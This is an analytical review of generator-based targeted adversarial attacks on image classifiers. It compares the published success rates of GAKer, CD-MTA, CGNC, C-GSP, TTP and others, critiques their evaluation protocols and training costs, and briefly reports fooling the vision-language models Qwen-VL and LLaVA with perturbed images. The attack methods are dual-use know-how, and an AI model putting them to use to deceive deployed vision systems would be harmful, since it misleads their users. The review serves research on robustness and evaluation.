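### GAKer: matching the features of an example image

Sun and colleagues' generator, GAKer (Generalized Adversarial Attacker), uses a classifier with its final layer removed, so that it outputs a list of features instead of class scores. This network, F, stays frozen during training. One training step works as follows:

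1. Run the target image t through F to get its feature vector F(t).
2. Pass the vector through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them.
3. In every residual block of the generator, resize the result with another small layer and combine it with the photograph's features.
4. Clip the generator's output to within the perturbation budget of the photograph x, which gives x′.
5. Compute the loss and update the generator.

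The loss is

J = D(F(x′), F(t)) + 0.5 · D(F(x′ − x), F(t)),

where D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The first term pulls the features of the perturbed image towards those of the target, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues say that training also keeps the result visually consistent with the photograph, but the loss has no term for that. Only the clipping enforces it.

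The loss contains no class label. The generator also receives the feature vector that its output has to match, so it can learn a general way of turning feature vectors into perturbations. With 325 pictures for each of 200 classes, it trains on 65,000 different vectors, whereas a one-hot generator would train on 200.

### How much strength GAKer loses on unseen classes

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer for 20 epochs on 200 known classes and tested it on those and on the other 800. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16:

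| Classifier under attack | Known classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 96.6 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4 | 23.1 |
| VGG-19 | 82.2 | 26.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0 | 23.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3 | 5.9 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| CLIP | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| **Transfer average** | **53.3** | **12.8** |

GAKer's success rate falls by more than half against the surrogate and by about three quarters against other classifiers. (The paper's text gives 41.69% as the rate against VGG-19, but its table lists that figure as the rate against the surrogate.) Success also varies greatly between classes. Most of the 800 classes have rates above 50%, apparently against the surrogate, so the rest must have very low rates for the mean to be 41.7%.

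GAKer does better on unseen classes when it is trained on more known ones. It did poorly with 10 or 50 known classes, but with 500 it reached 49.5% against the surrogate on a set of 500 unseen classes. Sun and colleagues chose 200 to limit training time.

Choosing the 200 classes to be as different from one another as possible, rather than at random, raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by 16.5 points on known classes. This gives some support to C-GSP's practice of grouping diverse classes, although distinctive classes may simply be easier targets.

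The 800 "unseen" classes were absent only from the generator's training. The ResNet-50 that extracts the features had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it could already distinguish those 800. An attacker whose target class is missing from the surrogate's training data faces a harder problem.

Sun and colleagues also tried GAKer on Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. They asked each model whether the image contained the target, a class the generator was not trained on. Qwen-VL answered yes for 52.6% of attacked images and 8.2% of unaltered ones, and LLaVA for 56.5% and 7.0%. Causing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is much easier than making a model choose the target from 1,000 labels. Qwen-VL failed to recognise the original object in only 33.8% of the attacked images, so it must often have reported both objects.

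### CD-MTA: keeping the layout of the example

GAKer compresses the example image into a single vector, which loses most of the information about where things are. A later generator, CD-MTA, keeps the layout. Its encoder turns the photograph and the example into 256 feature maps each, with 56 × 56 positions per map. A feature injection module then rescales and shifts the photograph's features with almost the same formula as DGTA-PI. Convolution layers compute γ and β from the example's features. In CD-MTA, γ and β have separate values at every position, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the photograph's 256 maps at that position. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation.

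CD-MTA trains with two losses, neither of which uses a label. The main loss is the cosine distance between the surrogate's middle-layer responses to the perturbed image and to the target example. The second is computed by passing the perturbed image back through the generator's own encoder, and it is lower when the perturbation preserves the target's features there. Because the second loss doesn't involve the surrogate, it should make the generator less dependent on that one classifier.

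The attack fails completely without the main loss. Adding the second loss raises the average over eight unseen classifiers by only 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the surrogate, although the gain when transferring from ResNet-50 to DeiT is 7.2 points. In ResNet-50, layers with a 14 by 14 grid worked best on unseen classes, and the final class scores did worse. Middle layers had also proved useful for transfer in TTAA.

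The code repository *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)*, by tgoncalv, uses GAKer's 200 classes for training by default and leaves them out of the ImageNet test, which makes the two generators comparable. The table below gives averages over the six victims that appear in both sets of results. The known-class scores come from Sun and colleagues:

| Surrogate | C-GSP, known (%) | ESMA, known (%) | GAKer, known (%) | GAKer, unseen (%) | CD-MTA, unseen (%) |
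|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 14.2 | 26.0 |
| VGG-19 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 49.7 | 13.8 | 26.3 |

On unseen classes, CD-MTA nearly doubles GAKer's success with two of the surrogates and almost triples it with VGG-19. With VGG-19, its success is close to that of the other generators on classes they were trained on. The surrogate may explain part of this, since tgoncalv's default is a VGG-19 with batch normalisation and Sun and colleagues may have used the plain network. With ResNet-50, CD-MTA's success on unseen classes is still 14 points below C-GSP's on known classes and 36 below ESMA's.

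On known classes, GAKer loses little by taking an image instead of a label. It beats C-GSP with every surrogate, trails ESMA slightly with two and beats it by 22 points with DenseNet-121. Single-target generators are harder to beat. Sun and colleagues trained TTP for ten of the known classes and compared it with GAKer on seven unseen classifiers. TTP won by 12 points with VGG-19 as the surrogate and by 5 with DenseNet-121, but lost by 8 with ResNet-50.

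Strong adversarial training stops CD-MTA, as it stopped TTP. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of limited size per pixel, CD-MTA's success rate on unseen classes was at most 0.56%.

### Victims trained on other data

In the eight-class protocol, the generator, the surrogate and the victims are all trained on ImageNet. The CD-MTA paper argues that this makes the test too easy, because the owner of a real classifier usually keeps its training data private and may not publish its list of classes. Wang and colleagues made a similar objection in 2023, calling it impractical to assume that an attacker can train a substitute model on the victim's data.

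The objection also applies to tests described as cross-domain. Fang and colleagues trained CGNC on MS-COCO photographs and comic books, and described the attacker as knowing nothing about the distribution of the victim's training data. But the surrogate was still an ImageNet classifier and the targets were still eight ImageNet classes, so only the images that the generator learned to perturb had changed.

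In the earlier *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target...*, Inkawhich (2021) matched the victim's classes with the most closely related surrogate classes and used those as stand-ins. Targeted attacks could succeed this way even when the two models had no labels in common. CD-MTA needs no such matching, because it takes the target from an example image.

Its designers trained it on ImageNet and attacked classifiers for seven other datasets. The last column below gives a useful baseline, the same generator trained without its main loss, which has no guidance from a surrogate. The surrogate is ResNet-50, and the scores for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three classifiers:

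| Victim's dataset | Number of classes | CD-MTA (%) | Without the main loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 19.3 | 6.9 |

The results for birds, aircraft and cars are the most impressive. With a single picture and without the classifier's training data, the attack makes the classifier name one chosen car model out of 196 in 12% of attempts, far above the 0.5% expected by chance. The ten-class results are weaker than they look, since an attack that only scrambled the classifier's answers would hit the target about 10% of the time. On STL-10, the surrogate's guidance adds only 2 points.

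The CD-MTA paper reports a lead of up to 17.26 points over earlier methods in these tests. That figure is its lead over GAKer on SVHN, where GAKer scored 2.0%. CGNC scored 9.9% on SVHN, so CD-MTA's lead over the better of the two is 9.4 points.

The seven datasets are also more like ImageNet than their separate label lists suggest. ImageNet contains dozens of bird species and several kinds of car and aircraft, so a surrogate trained on it has useful features for all three. The digits in SVHN are the clearest example of classes the surrogate was never trained to recognise.

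### Whether a text description could do the same

A text-conditioned generator can take any class name as input, so CGNC could work on new classes without further training. The CD-MTA paper tested this by training CGNC on the same 200 classes and giving it the names of the other 800. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate, CGNC succeeded in 2.8% of attempts against the surrogate and averaged 1.0% over eight other classifiers. On those eight, GAKer averaged 13.8% and CD-MTA 28.5%. CGNC's rates are above the 0.1% expected by chance, so the class names help a little, but not enough to be useful.

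A likely reason is that CGNC was trained on only 200 different sentences. It can lower its cross-entropy loss by telling those sentences apart, and it can do that by treating each embedding as an arbitrary code. Training therefore does little to teach it how to handle the embeddings in between, where a new class name would fall.

The CD-MTA paper tested whether CGNC and GAKer fall back on their training classes by generating 40,000 adversarial examples aimed only at unseen classes and examining the classifier's wrong predictions. For CGNC and GAKer, about 30% of these predictions were among the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise and a similar share for CD-MTA. This shows some fallback, but the 10-point excess is far too small to explain why CGNC almost always misses the target class.

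It is hard to tell how thoroughly they trained CGNC. They state that every method saw 65,000 pairs of images per epoch. Over CGNC's ten epochs, that gives each class 3,250 pairs, a twentieth of what it would get from ten epochs on all of ImageNet. But they also report almost 28 hours per CGNC epoch, which works out to 1.5 seconds per pair at that size. That time would make more sense for an epoch covering the full 1.28 million images.

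The test is therefore stronger evidence against CGNC than against text conditioning in general. Dual-Flow might do better, because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of captions to connect words with images, but Chen and colleagues' main comparisons use only the eight classes it was trained on. A fairer test of text conditioning would train a generator on thousands of varied descriptions, with a loss that matches features instead of labels.

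The surrogate could also take text as input. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of several sentences and choosing the closest, so it can score an image against any description without having learned a fixed list of labels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) proposes using CLIP and textual concepts to attack classifiers unrelated to CLIP. This gives the attacker a training signal for any class that has a name, but it doesn't show that a trained generator can target a new class from its name without more training.

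### What it costs to add one class

The first three times in this table are Sun and colleagues' measurements on one graphics card. The time for CGNC is the earlier estimate for its surrogate passes alone:

| How the attacker adds a class | Extra training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a TTP generator for it | One single-target generator | 13 hours |
| Retrain C-GSP on a list of 200 classes | 20 epochs | 74 hours |
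| Retrain ESMA on a list of 200 classes | 20 epochs | 136 hours |
| Fine-tune CGNC on it | 5 epochs | 46 hours |
| Fine-tune Dual-Flow on it | 10,000 steps | Not reported |
| Show GAKer or CD-MTA an example image | None | None |

For a single new class, retraining a shared generator is the worst option, and training a new single-target generator takes much less time. Retraining makes sense when many classes are added together. With 200 new classes, it takes 22 minutes per class for C-GSP and 41 for ESMA.

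The fine-tuning rows are less certain because both Fang et al. and Chen et al. fine-tuned only on classes the shared generator had already learned. A new class might take longer. Fine-tuning also produces a generator that targets only one class, so an attacker who wanted to keep the old targets would have to store both generators or mix old and new classes during training.

Sun and colleagues calculate that training to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 132 hours with GAKer and 13,100 with TTP. The saving over C-GSP is much smaller. C-GSP takes 370 hours in total, assuming that the classes arrive in five batches of 200 and that it is retrained for each batch. For the first batch alone, GAKer takes almost twice as long as C-GSP.

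The retrained generators would also succeed more often. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, GAKer's success rate would average about 23% over all 1,000 classes (0.2 × 58.8 + 0.8 × 14.2). Five C-GSP generators would average about 40% if the other four did as well as the first. GAKer would therefore reach a little over half their success rate with about a third of the training time.

CD-MTA reports 72.5 hours of training for its own generator, 205 for GAKer, and 277 for CGNC on a different GPU. The difference in speed may not be real, because the older methods' epochs may have included more images. If each epoch had 65,000 pairs, GAKer would have taken seven times as long per pair as CD-MTA.

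### Dependence on the example image

A label-conditioned generator learns from what the surrogate has learned about the whole class, while GAKer and CD-MTA depend on the image they are given. A photograph of a trench coat usually also shows a person and a street, and the target features include all of them.

Sun and colleagues found that the quality of the training pictures significantly affected the attack's success. They compared the 325 pictures per class with the lowest classification loss, the 325 with the highest, and 325 chosen at random. Using more than 325 per class slightly lowered success, which they attributed to blurred or partly hidden objects in the extra pictures.

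Sun and colleagues also used loss to choose the pictures for testing. For known classes, GAKer received the training picture with the lowest loss. For unseen classes, it received one of ten validation pictures with low losses. Ranking pictures by loss requires a classifier that already knows the class. An attacker could instead pick a clear picture by eye, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but their success rates don't measure how well an ordinary snapshot would work. CD-MTA was also trained on the 325 lowest-loss pictures per class, but it was tested on randomly paired images, so its results may be a better guide to how well ordinary pictures work.

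Averages over many examples do not show the risk for an attacker who has only one. Repeating the attack towards the same class with each of its 50 ImageNet validation pictures would show how much the choice of picture matters. This matters most for impersonation, which the CD-MTA paper describes as a case where the attacker has at least one picture of the target but none of the victim model's training data. The paper's seven datasets do not include a face-recognition test, so it is still unknown how well one photograph of a person would work.

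## What the published comparisons can and cannot show

Eight generators have scores on the eight-class protocol. Chen and colleagues collected most of the figures below alongside their own for Dual-Flow, and the TGAF figures come from Liu and colleagues. Where papers report different averages for a method, the table gives both. It leaves out the fine-tuned specialists because each starts from a shared generator.

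| Year | Attack | Networks for eight classes | Transfer average from Inception-v3 (%) | Transfer average from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | GAP | 8 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| 2019 | CD-AP | 8 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| 2021 | TTP | 8 | 46.0 or 31.1 | 60.1 |
| 2021 | C-GSP | 1 | 51.1 or 42.7 | 47.0 or 40.5 |
| 2023 | DGTA-PI | 8 | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| 2024 | CGNC | 1 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| 2025 | Dual-Flow | 1 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
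| 2026 | TGAF | 1 | 68.9 | 64.3 |

With ResNet-152 as surrogate, single-target generators led for years. Among shared generators, C-GSP was at least 13 points behind the single-target TTP, and CGNC was 7 points behind the single-target DGTA-PI. TGAF comes within about a point of DGTA-PI, and Dual-Flow beats it by 5.3 points. With Inception-v3, CGNC already matches DGTA-PI, while TGAF and Dual-Flow lead it by 16 and 21 points. At face value, shared generators have caught up with single-target generators trained from scratch, but the size of any earlier gap depends on the surrogate.

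The papers are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Chen and colleagues almost certainly reprinted Fang and colleagues' figures for GAP, TTP and DGTA-PI, since the two sets match to the second decimal. Liu and colleagues' figures for CGNC differ from the originals by at most 0.09 points, or about seven attempts in 8,000. They probably ran the published generator again, since a newly trained generator would have given results that differed more. Agreement between these papers is therefore weak evidence that a second training run would give the same result.

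### Two sets of scores for C-GSP

Yang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues report the same scores for C-GSP on every ordinarily trained network except two:

| Surrogate and victim | C-GSP, Yang and colleagues (%) | C-GSP, Fang and colleagues (%) | CGNC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 |
| Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-152 to Inception-v4 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 51.5 |
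| ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.1 | 20.3 | 34.2 |

CGNC's lead over C-GSP depends heavily on which C-GSP scores are used. With the lower scores, CGNC leads by 10.1 points from Inception-v3 and 17.9 from ResNet-152. With the original scores, which Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use, it leads by 1.7 and 11.4.

A likely explanation is that the two teams downloaded different versions of the victim networks, which can have the same name but different weights. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 benchmark that the torchvision library now offers updated ResNet weights that are harder to attack than the old ones. The scores also fit this explanation. In Fang and colleagues' figures for C-GSP and CGNC, Inception-ResNet-v2 is 10 to 17 points harder to attack than Inception-v4, and the gap is similar for TGAF and Dual-Flow. In Yang and colleagues' figures for C-GSP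 and CD-AP, the two networks are within 3 points of each other. The exception is TTP, for which Yang and colleagues also found a 10-point gap.

If this explanation is right, Fang and colleagues had good reason to measure C-GSP again on the networks they used for CGNC. Using the original C-GSP figures would then compare the two generators on different pairs of networks, and the 1.7-point lead would be too small. They also compared the generators on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where CGNC led by 9.8 points from Inception-v3.

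But in that larger test C-GSP succeeded on only 84.3% of attempts against its own surrogate, compared with 93.4% in Yang and colleagues' paper. CGNC's rate against the surrogate barely changed, so the new images are unlikely to be the cause. Fang and colleagues may have used a weaker copy of C-GSP or a different copy of Inception-v3. CGNC's lead with Inception-v3 as the surrogate could be from about 2 to 10 points. On ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, where there is no known conflict, the lead averages 6.6 points.

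In their table of single-target attacks, Fang and colleagues reuse Yang and colleagues' CD-AP scores for both Inception networks. A reader who combines their tables would see CD-AP 11 points ahead of C-GSP on Inception-v4, although Yang and colleagues found C-GSP 9 points ahead when they tested both.

A simple check is to leave out Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 and average the other four victims:

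| Attack | From Inception-v3, four victims (%) | From ResNet-152, four victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTP | 38.9 or 25.4 | 68.2 |
| C-GSP | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| DGTA-PI | 48.4 | 72.8 |
| CGNC | 52.3 | 66.2 |
| Dual-Flow | 75.0 | 74.1 |
| TGAF | 69.4 | 69.8 |

With ResNet-152 as surrogate, Dual-Flow's lead over DGTA-PI shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.3, and TGAF falls 3 points behind DGTA-PI. Most of Dual-Flow's lead had come from Inception-v4, where it scored 71.9% and DGTA-PI 53.6%. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, both newer shared generators still lead DGTA-PI by more than 20 points. The evidence that shared generators have overtaken single-target ones is therefore much stronger with Inception-v3 as surrogate than with ResNet-152.

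### Two sets of scores for TTP

For TTP with Inception-v3 as surrogate, Yang and colleagues report an average of 46.0% and Fang and colleagues report 31.1%. Fang and colleagues' scores are lower on all six victims, by 10 to 23 points. On ResNet-152, they report 16.4% instead of 39.4%. The scores probably come from separately trained TTP generators, because different copies of one or two victims could not explain a drop on all six.

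Whoever trains TTP must choose many settings, including the number of photographs, the number of epochs and the image size. In its main comparison, the original TTP paper used VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 as surrogates and found TTP ahead of GAP and CD-AP with all three. In Fang and colleagues' table, which uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TTP is behind both GAP and CD-AP. Either TTP works poorly with Inception-v3 or the settings were unsuitable, and Yang and colleagues' higher figure makes the settings a more likely cause.

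The same problem could affect DGTA-PI, which uses TTP's loss. With ResNet-152, Fang and colleagues' averages for TTP and DGTA-PI match those Feng and colleagues published, so both rows probably come from the same set of experiments. If DGTA-PI was also undertrained from Inception-v3 in those experiments, its 52.8% is too low. Adding TTP's full 15-point discrepancy would raise it to about 68%, well above CGNC and almost level with TGAF, but still 6 points below Dual-Flow.

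### DenseNet-201 and DenseNet-121

Yang and colleagues list DenseNet-201 among their victim models but label its column only "DN". Fang and colleagues and the two later papers list the same C-GSP scores, 46.4% and 64.2%, under DenseNet-121, possibly because the abbreviated heading was misread.

Fang and colleagues' own tests show that the label matters. They measured C-GSP and CGNC against DenseNet-121 on JPEG-compressed images. With Inception-v3 as the source model, C-GSP succeeded on 53.4% of lightly compressed images, 7 points more than the 46.4% listed for it without compression. Compression normally weakens an attack, and it lowered CGNC's rate by a point, so the 46.4% almost certainly belongs to the other DenseNet. On the 50,000 validation images, they measured C-GSP's success rate on DenseNet-121 at 57.3%.

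Using 57.3% instead of 46.4% would raise C-GSP's transfer average from Inception-v3 by 1.8 points, enough to cancel CGNC's 1.7-point lead over the original scores. The label makes less difference for transfer from ResNet-152. The abstract of the CGNC paper highlights an improvement of 21.46 points on DenseNet-121, but this is CGNC's score on that network minus C-GSP's on DenseNet-201. CGNC still leads by a wide margin when both attacks face the same network. Its lead is 18.5 points on DenseNet-201, using the 82.7% CGNC score from Fang and colleagues' ablation, and 24.1 points on DenseNet-121, using the validation images.

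### How large a difference needs to be

Even with perfectly matched victims, eight classes are a small sample of 1,000. CGNC's success rates on the eight, with ResNet-152 as surrogate, have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the eight were a random draw from ImageNet, the standard error of their mean would be

11 / √8 ≈ 3.9 points.

Two attacks tested on the same eight classes share some of the class-to-class variation, so the difference between them is more precise than either average. Masked fine-tuning, for example, raised CGNC's average by 10.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 calculated from the eight per-class gains. The gap between unrelated generators probably varies more from class to class than the gap between a generator and its fine-tuned copies. A lead of 2 or 3 points on the eight-class protocol is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger on the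 other 992 classes. This applies to the comparison of TGAF with DGTA-PI, and to that of Dual-Flow with DGTA-PI on the four undisputed victims.

Yang and colleagues report three very different success rates for C-GSP from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 at a budget of 16: 45.0% in the main test, 61.9% in a test that also covers smaller budgets, and 81.9% in a test of different training images. The appendix does not name the target classes for the last two, and fewer or easier targets would explain the higher rates. The spread among the three rates is wider than the gap between C-GSP and Dual-Flow in the table.

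Training adds randomness because a generator starts from random weights and sees images in random order. The papers report one result for each pair of networks, with no range over repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much of a small lead is due to chance.

### What differs besides sharing

The table compares finished attacks, which differ in many ways apart from the number of classes per network:

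| Attack | Networks | Loss | Additional training steps | Outside information about the class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-AP | 8 | Cross-entropy, possibly relativistic | None | None | Not stated |
| TTP | 8 | Distribution matching | Altered copies, blur | Photographs | Not stated for this test |
| DGTA-PI | 8 | Distribution matching | Altered copies | Photographs | Not stated |
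| C-GSP | 1 | Cross-entropy | Blur | None | About 1.6 million |
| CGNC | 1 | Cross-entropy | Altered copies | CLIP text embedding | 1.6 million |
| TGAF | 1 | Cross-entropy | Masks | Stable Diffusion's grids | 1.6 million |
| Dual-Flow | 1 | Cross-entropy | Training along the path | Stable Diffusion itself | At most 50,000 |

C-GSP, CGNC and TGAF also use tanh to keep the perturbation within its budget, while CD-AP clips it. Dual-Flow's network has roughly 110 times as many parameters as GAP's.

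Yang and colleagues attribute C-GSP's lead over CD-AP mainly to replacing clipping with tanh and adding blur during training, not to sharing a generator across classes. They tested both changes on single-target generators built on CD-AP, so an attacker could use both and still train one network per class.

The later methods raise the same problem. Without its masks, TGAF would score 60.0% with ResNet-152 as the source model, more than 5 points behind DGTA-PI. DGTA-PI does not use masks, but it might gain as much from them. TTAA also hides parts of the perturbation and beat TTP in most of its own tests, but none of the eight-class tables includes it, so DGTA-PI may not be the strongest single-target generator available.

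Some of the differences favour the single-target generators. TTP and DGTA-PI learn from real photographs of the target, and the single-target generators may also have had more training per class. With so many differences in both directions, subtracting one row from another does not isolate the performance lost by sharing a generator.

Yang and colleagues trained a single-target version of C-GSP for "sea lion" on MS-COCO photographs, with a budget of 10. When transferred from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, it succeeded on 29.8% of images, against 1.6% for a universal perturbation. They did not report the shared C-GSP's score in that test, which would have allowed a comparison of the two kinds of generator with the same network and loss.

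### The missing experiment

A researcher could measure the effect of sharing by training one generator design, such as C-GSP, in two ways. One copy would learn all eight classes, and eight more copies would learn one class each, with the class input held constant. Everything else would stay the same, including the loss, the blur, the surrogate and the photographs.

The amount of training needs the most care. If both approaches use the same total compute and the shared generator draws its classes evenly, each class also gets the same number of training images in both. Researchers usually match the epochs per network instead, which gives the single-target side eight times as much training. The experiment should match the total twice, first at the usual cost of a shared generator and then at the usual cost of eight single-target ones:

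| Comparison | Epochs for the shared generator | Epochs for each single-target generator | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total, short training | 10 | 1.25 | 1.6 million for both |
| Equal total, long training | 80 | 10 | 12.8 million for both |
| Equal epochs per network | 10 | 10 | 1.6 million for shared, 12.8 million for single-target |

The short and long comparisons could easily have different results. Training on other classes' images should help a shared generator most early on, while competition between classes for the same weights may matter more later. If the shared generator did better than the single-target generators after short training and worse after long training, sharing would be a good way to save compute but would limit the attack's eventual strength. If it did at least as well in both comparisons, there would be little reason to train eight networks.

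At 13 milliseconds per surrogate pass, the passes for the short comparison would take about four days on one graphics card, and those for the long comparison about a month. Two or three repeats with different random weights would show how much the results vary. The researcher could then repeat the short comparison with 50 classes, again giving each class 1.25 epochs. This would take about 12 days for each approach.

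Han and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 is the nearest published equivalent, and their shared generator outperformed the single-target generators by 3 to 9 points. But the test used only very small images and one amount of training.

### Long class lists and training hours

The single-target scores in the table cover only eight classes. Fang and colleagues tested shared generators on as many as 200 classes, but compared CGNC only with C-GSP. At 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues compared C-GSP only with iterative attacks. The original TTP paper reports results for 100 single-target generators, but with different surrogate and victim models. There is therefore no matched comparison of attack strength between shared and single-target generators at the large class counts where sharing would save the most.

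The data on computation are just as incomplete. Yang and colleagues measure the time needed to produce each perturbation but not the training time. Fang and colleagues count epochs, Chen and colleagues count steps, and Liu and colleagues give epochs and a batch size of 16. None of them reports training hours. The measured times come from Gao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the CD-MTA paper, which used different class lists and victim models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack requires, and a table with both hours and success rates would answer much of the practical question.

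Almost all of the scores were also measured at a budget of 16, and these attacks weaken quickly at smaller budgets. In Yang and colleagues' test, with Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-152 as victim, halving the budget to 8 cut C-GSP's success rate from 49.6% to 16.3%. When Fang and colleagues halved the budget with ResNet-152 as surrogate and VGG-16 as victim, CGNC fell from 63.4% to 21.5% and C-GSP from 45.9% to 15.5%, which narrowed CGNC's lead from 17.5 points to 6. Neither test included a single-target generator.

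### Vision transformers and other newer victims

The six ordinary victims and both surrogates in the eight-class protocol are convolutional networks. Fang and colleagues also attacked six networks based on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches linked by attention. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, CGNC averaged 49.8% on them and C-GSP 30.8%. Both did worst on the plain transformer, ViT-B/16, at 19.5% and 11.8% respectively. CGNC and C-GSP are both shared generators, and TGAF's tests on three attention-based classifiers also compared it only with other shared generators. Chen and colleagues report no such test for Dual-Flow.

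Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers more than a hundred attacks, and its victims include four transformers. It has no scores for C-GSP, CGNC, TGAF or Dual-Flow. Its three targeted generators are TTP, M3D and AIM. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers at once and reduces the disagreement between them, and AIM uses an additional image of the target. The table compares them with three iterative attacks. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, and the first column averages VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3:

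| Attack | Three convolutional networks (%) | ViT (%) | PiT (%) | Visformer (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP (generator) | 52.3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 47.8 | 30.5 |
| M3D (generator) | 76.0 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 76.4 | 60.5 |
| AIM (generator) | 36.9 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 40.4 | 24.6 |
| Logit (iterative) | 19.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| Everywhere (iterative) | 60.5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 | 54.7 |
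| L2T (iterative) | 82.8 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 |

Transformers vary in vulnerability as much as convolutional networks do. With M3D, Visformer, which mixes the two designs, is about as easy to fool as the convolutional victims, while ViT is much harder. M3D's large lead over TTP is another sign that the eight-class table may be missing strong competitors.

The best attack in this comparison is L2T, an iterative method that varies how it transforms the image from step to step. It beats all three generators on each of the four transformers and on average over the convolutional networks, even though it was designed for untargeted attacks. M3D does better on one victim, VGG-16, by 89.2% to 80.5%. ResNet-50 is a favourable surrogate for iterative attacks, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between different categories of attack can mislead. Still, a generator's large lead over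 the Logit attack is no longer evidence that it beats the best iterative methods.

The generator rows also need caution. TTP succeeded on 71.1% of attempts against ResNet-50, supposedly its surrogate, and on 71.8% against VGG-16. A generator normally does much better against its surrogate than against other networks, and in the original TTP paper it succeeded on about 98% of attempts against VGG-19 when that network was its surrogate. The newer ResNet weights that the benchmark recommends could partly explain the lower ResNet-50 result. It is also unclear which target classes the generators covered. The test images have assigned targets from across ImageNet, so a full test of TTP on them would need hundreds of generators.

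All three generators rarely succeed against strong defences. They succeeded on at most 0.2% of attempts against an adversarially trained classifier, 0.4% against randomised smoothing (which combines a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image) and 1.7% against DiffPure. The exception is HGD, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, where M3D succeeded on 80.2% of attempts. The other rates are far below the 28% to 56% that TGAF and Dual-Flow reached against the two adversarially trained networks in the eight-class papers, but those networks resist attacks only mildly.

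Wang and colleagues also object that many researchers test perturbed images without first saving them. A generator outputs fractional colour values, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. Rounding moves each value by at most 0.5, which is small next to a perturbation budget of 16, but JPEG compression changes the image more. When Fang and colleagues tested compression on attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, CGNC's success rate fell from 85.7% without compression to 82.9% at a JPEG quality of 90 and 77.4% at 70.

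The newest architectures in the benchmark, such as Swin, date from 2021. Many people now use models that answer questions about images instead of choosing from 1,000 labels, and there is little evidence on how these attacks perform against them. Sun and colleagues tested GAKer on Qwen-VL and LLaVA, but used only yes-or-no questions and did not include a single-target generator.
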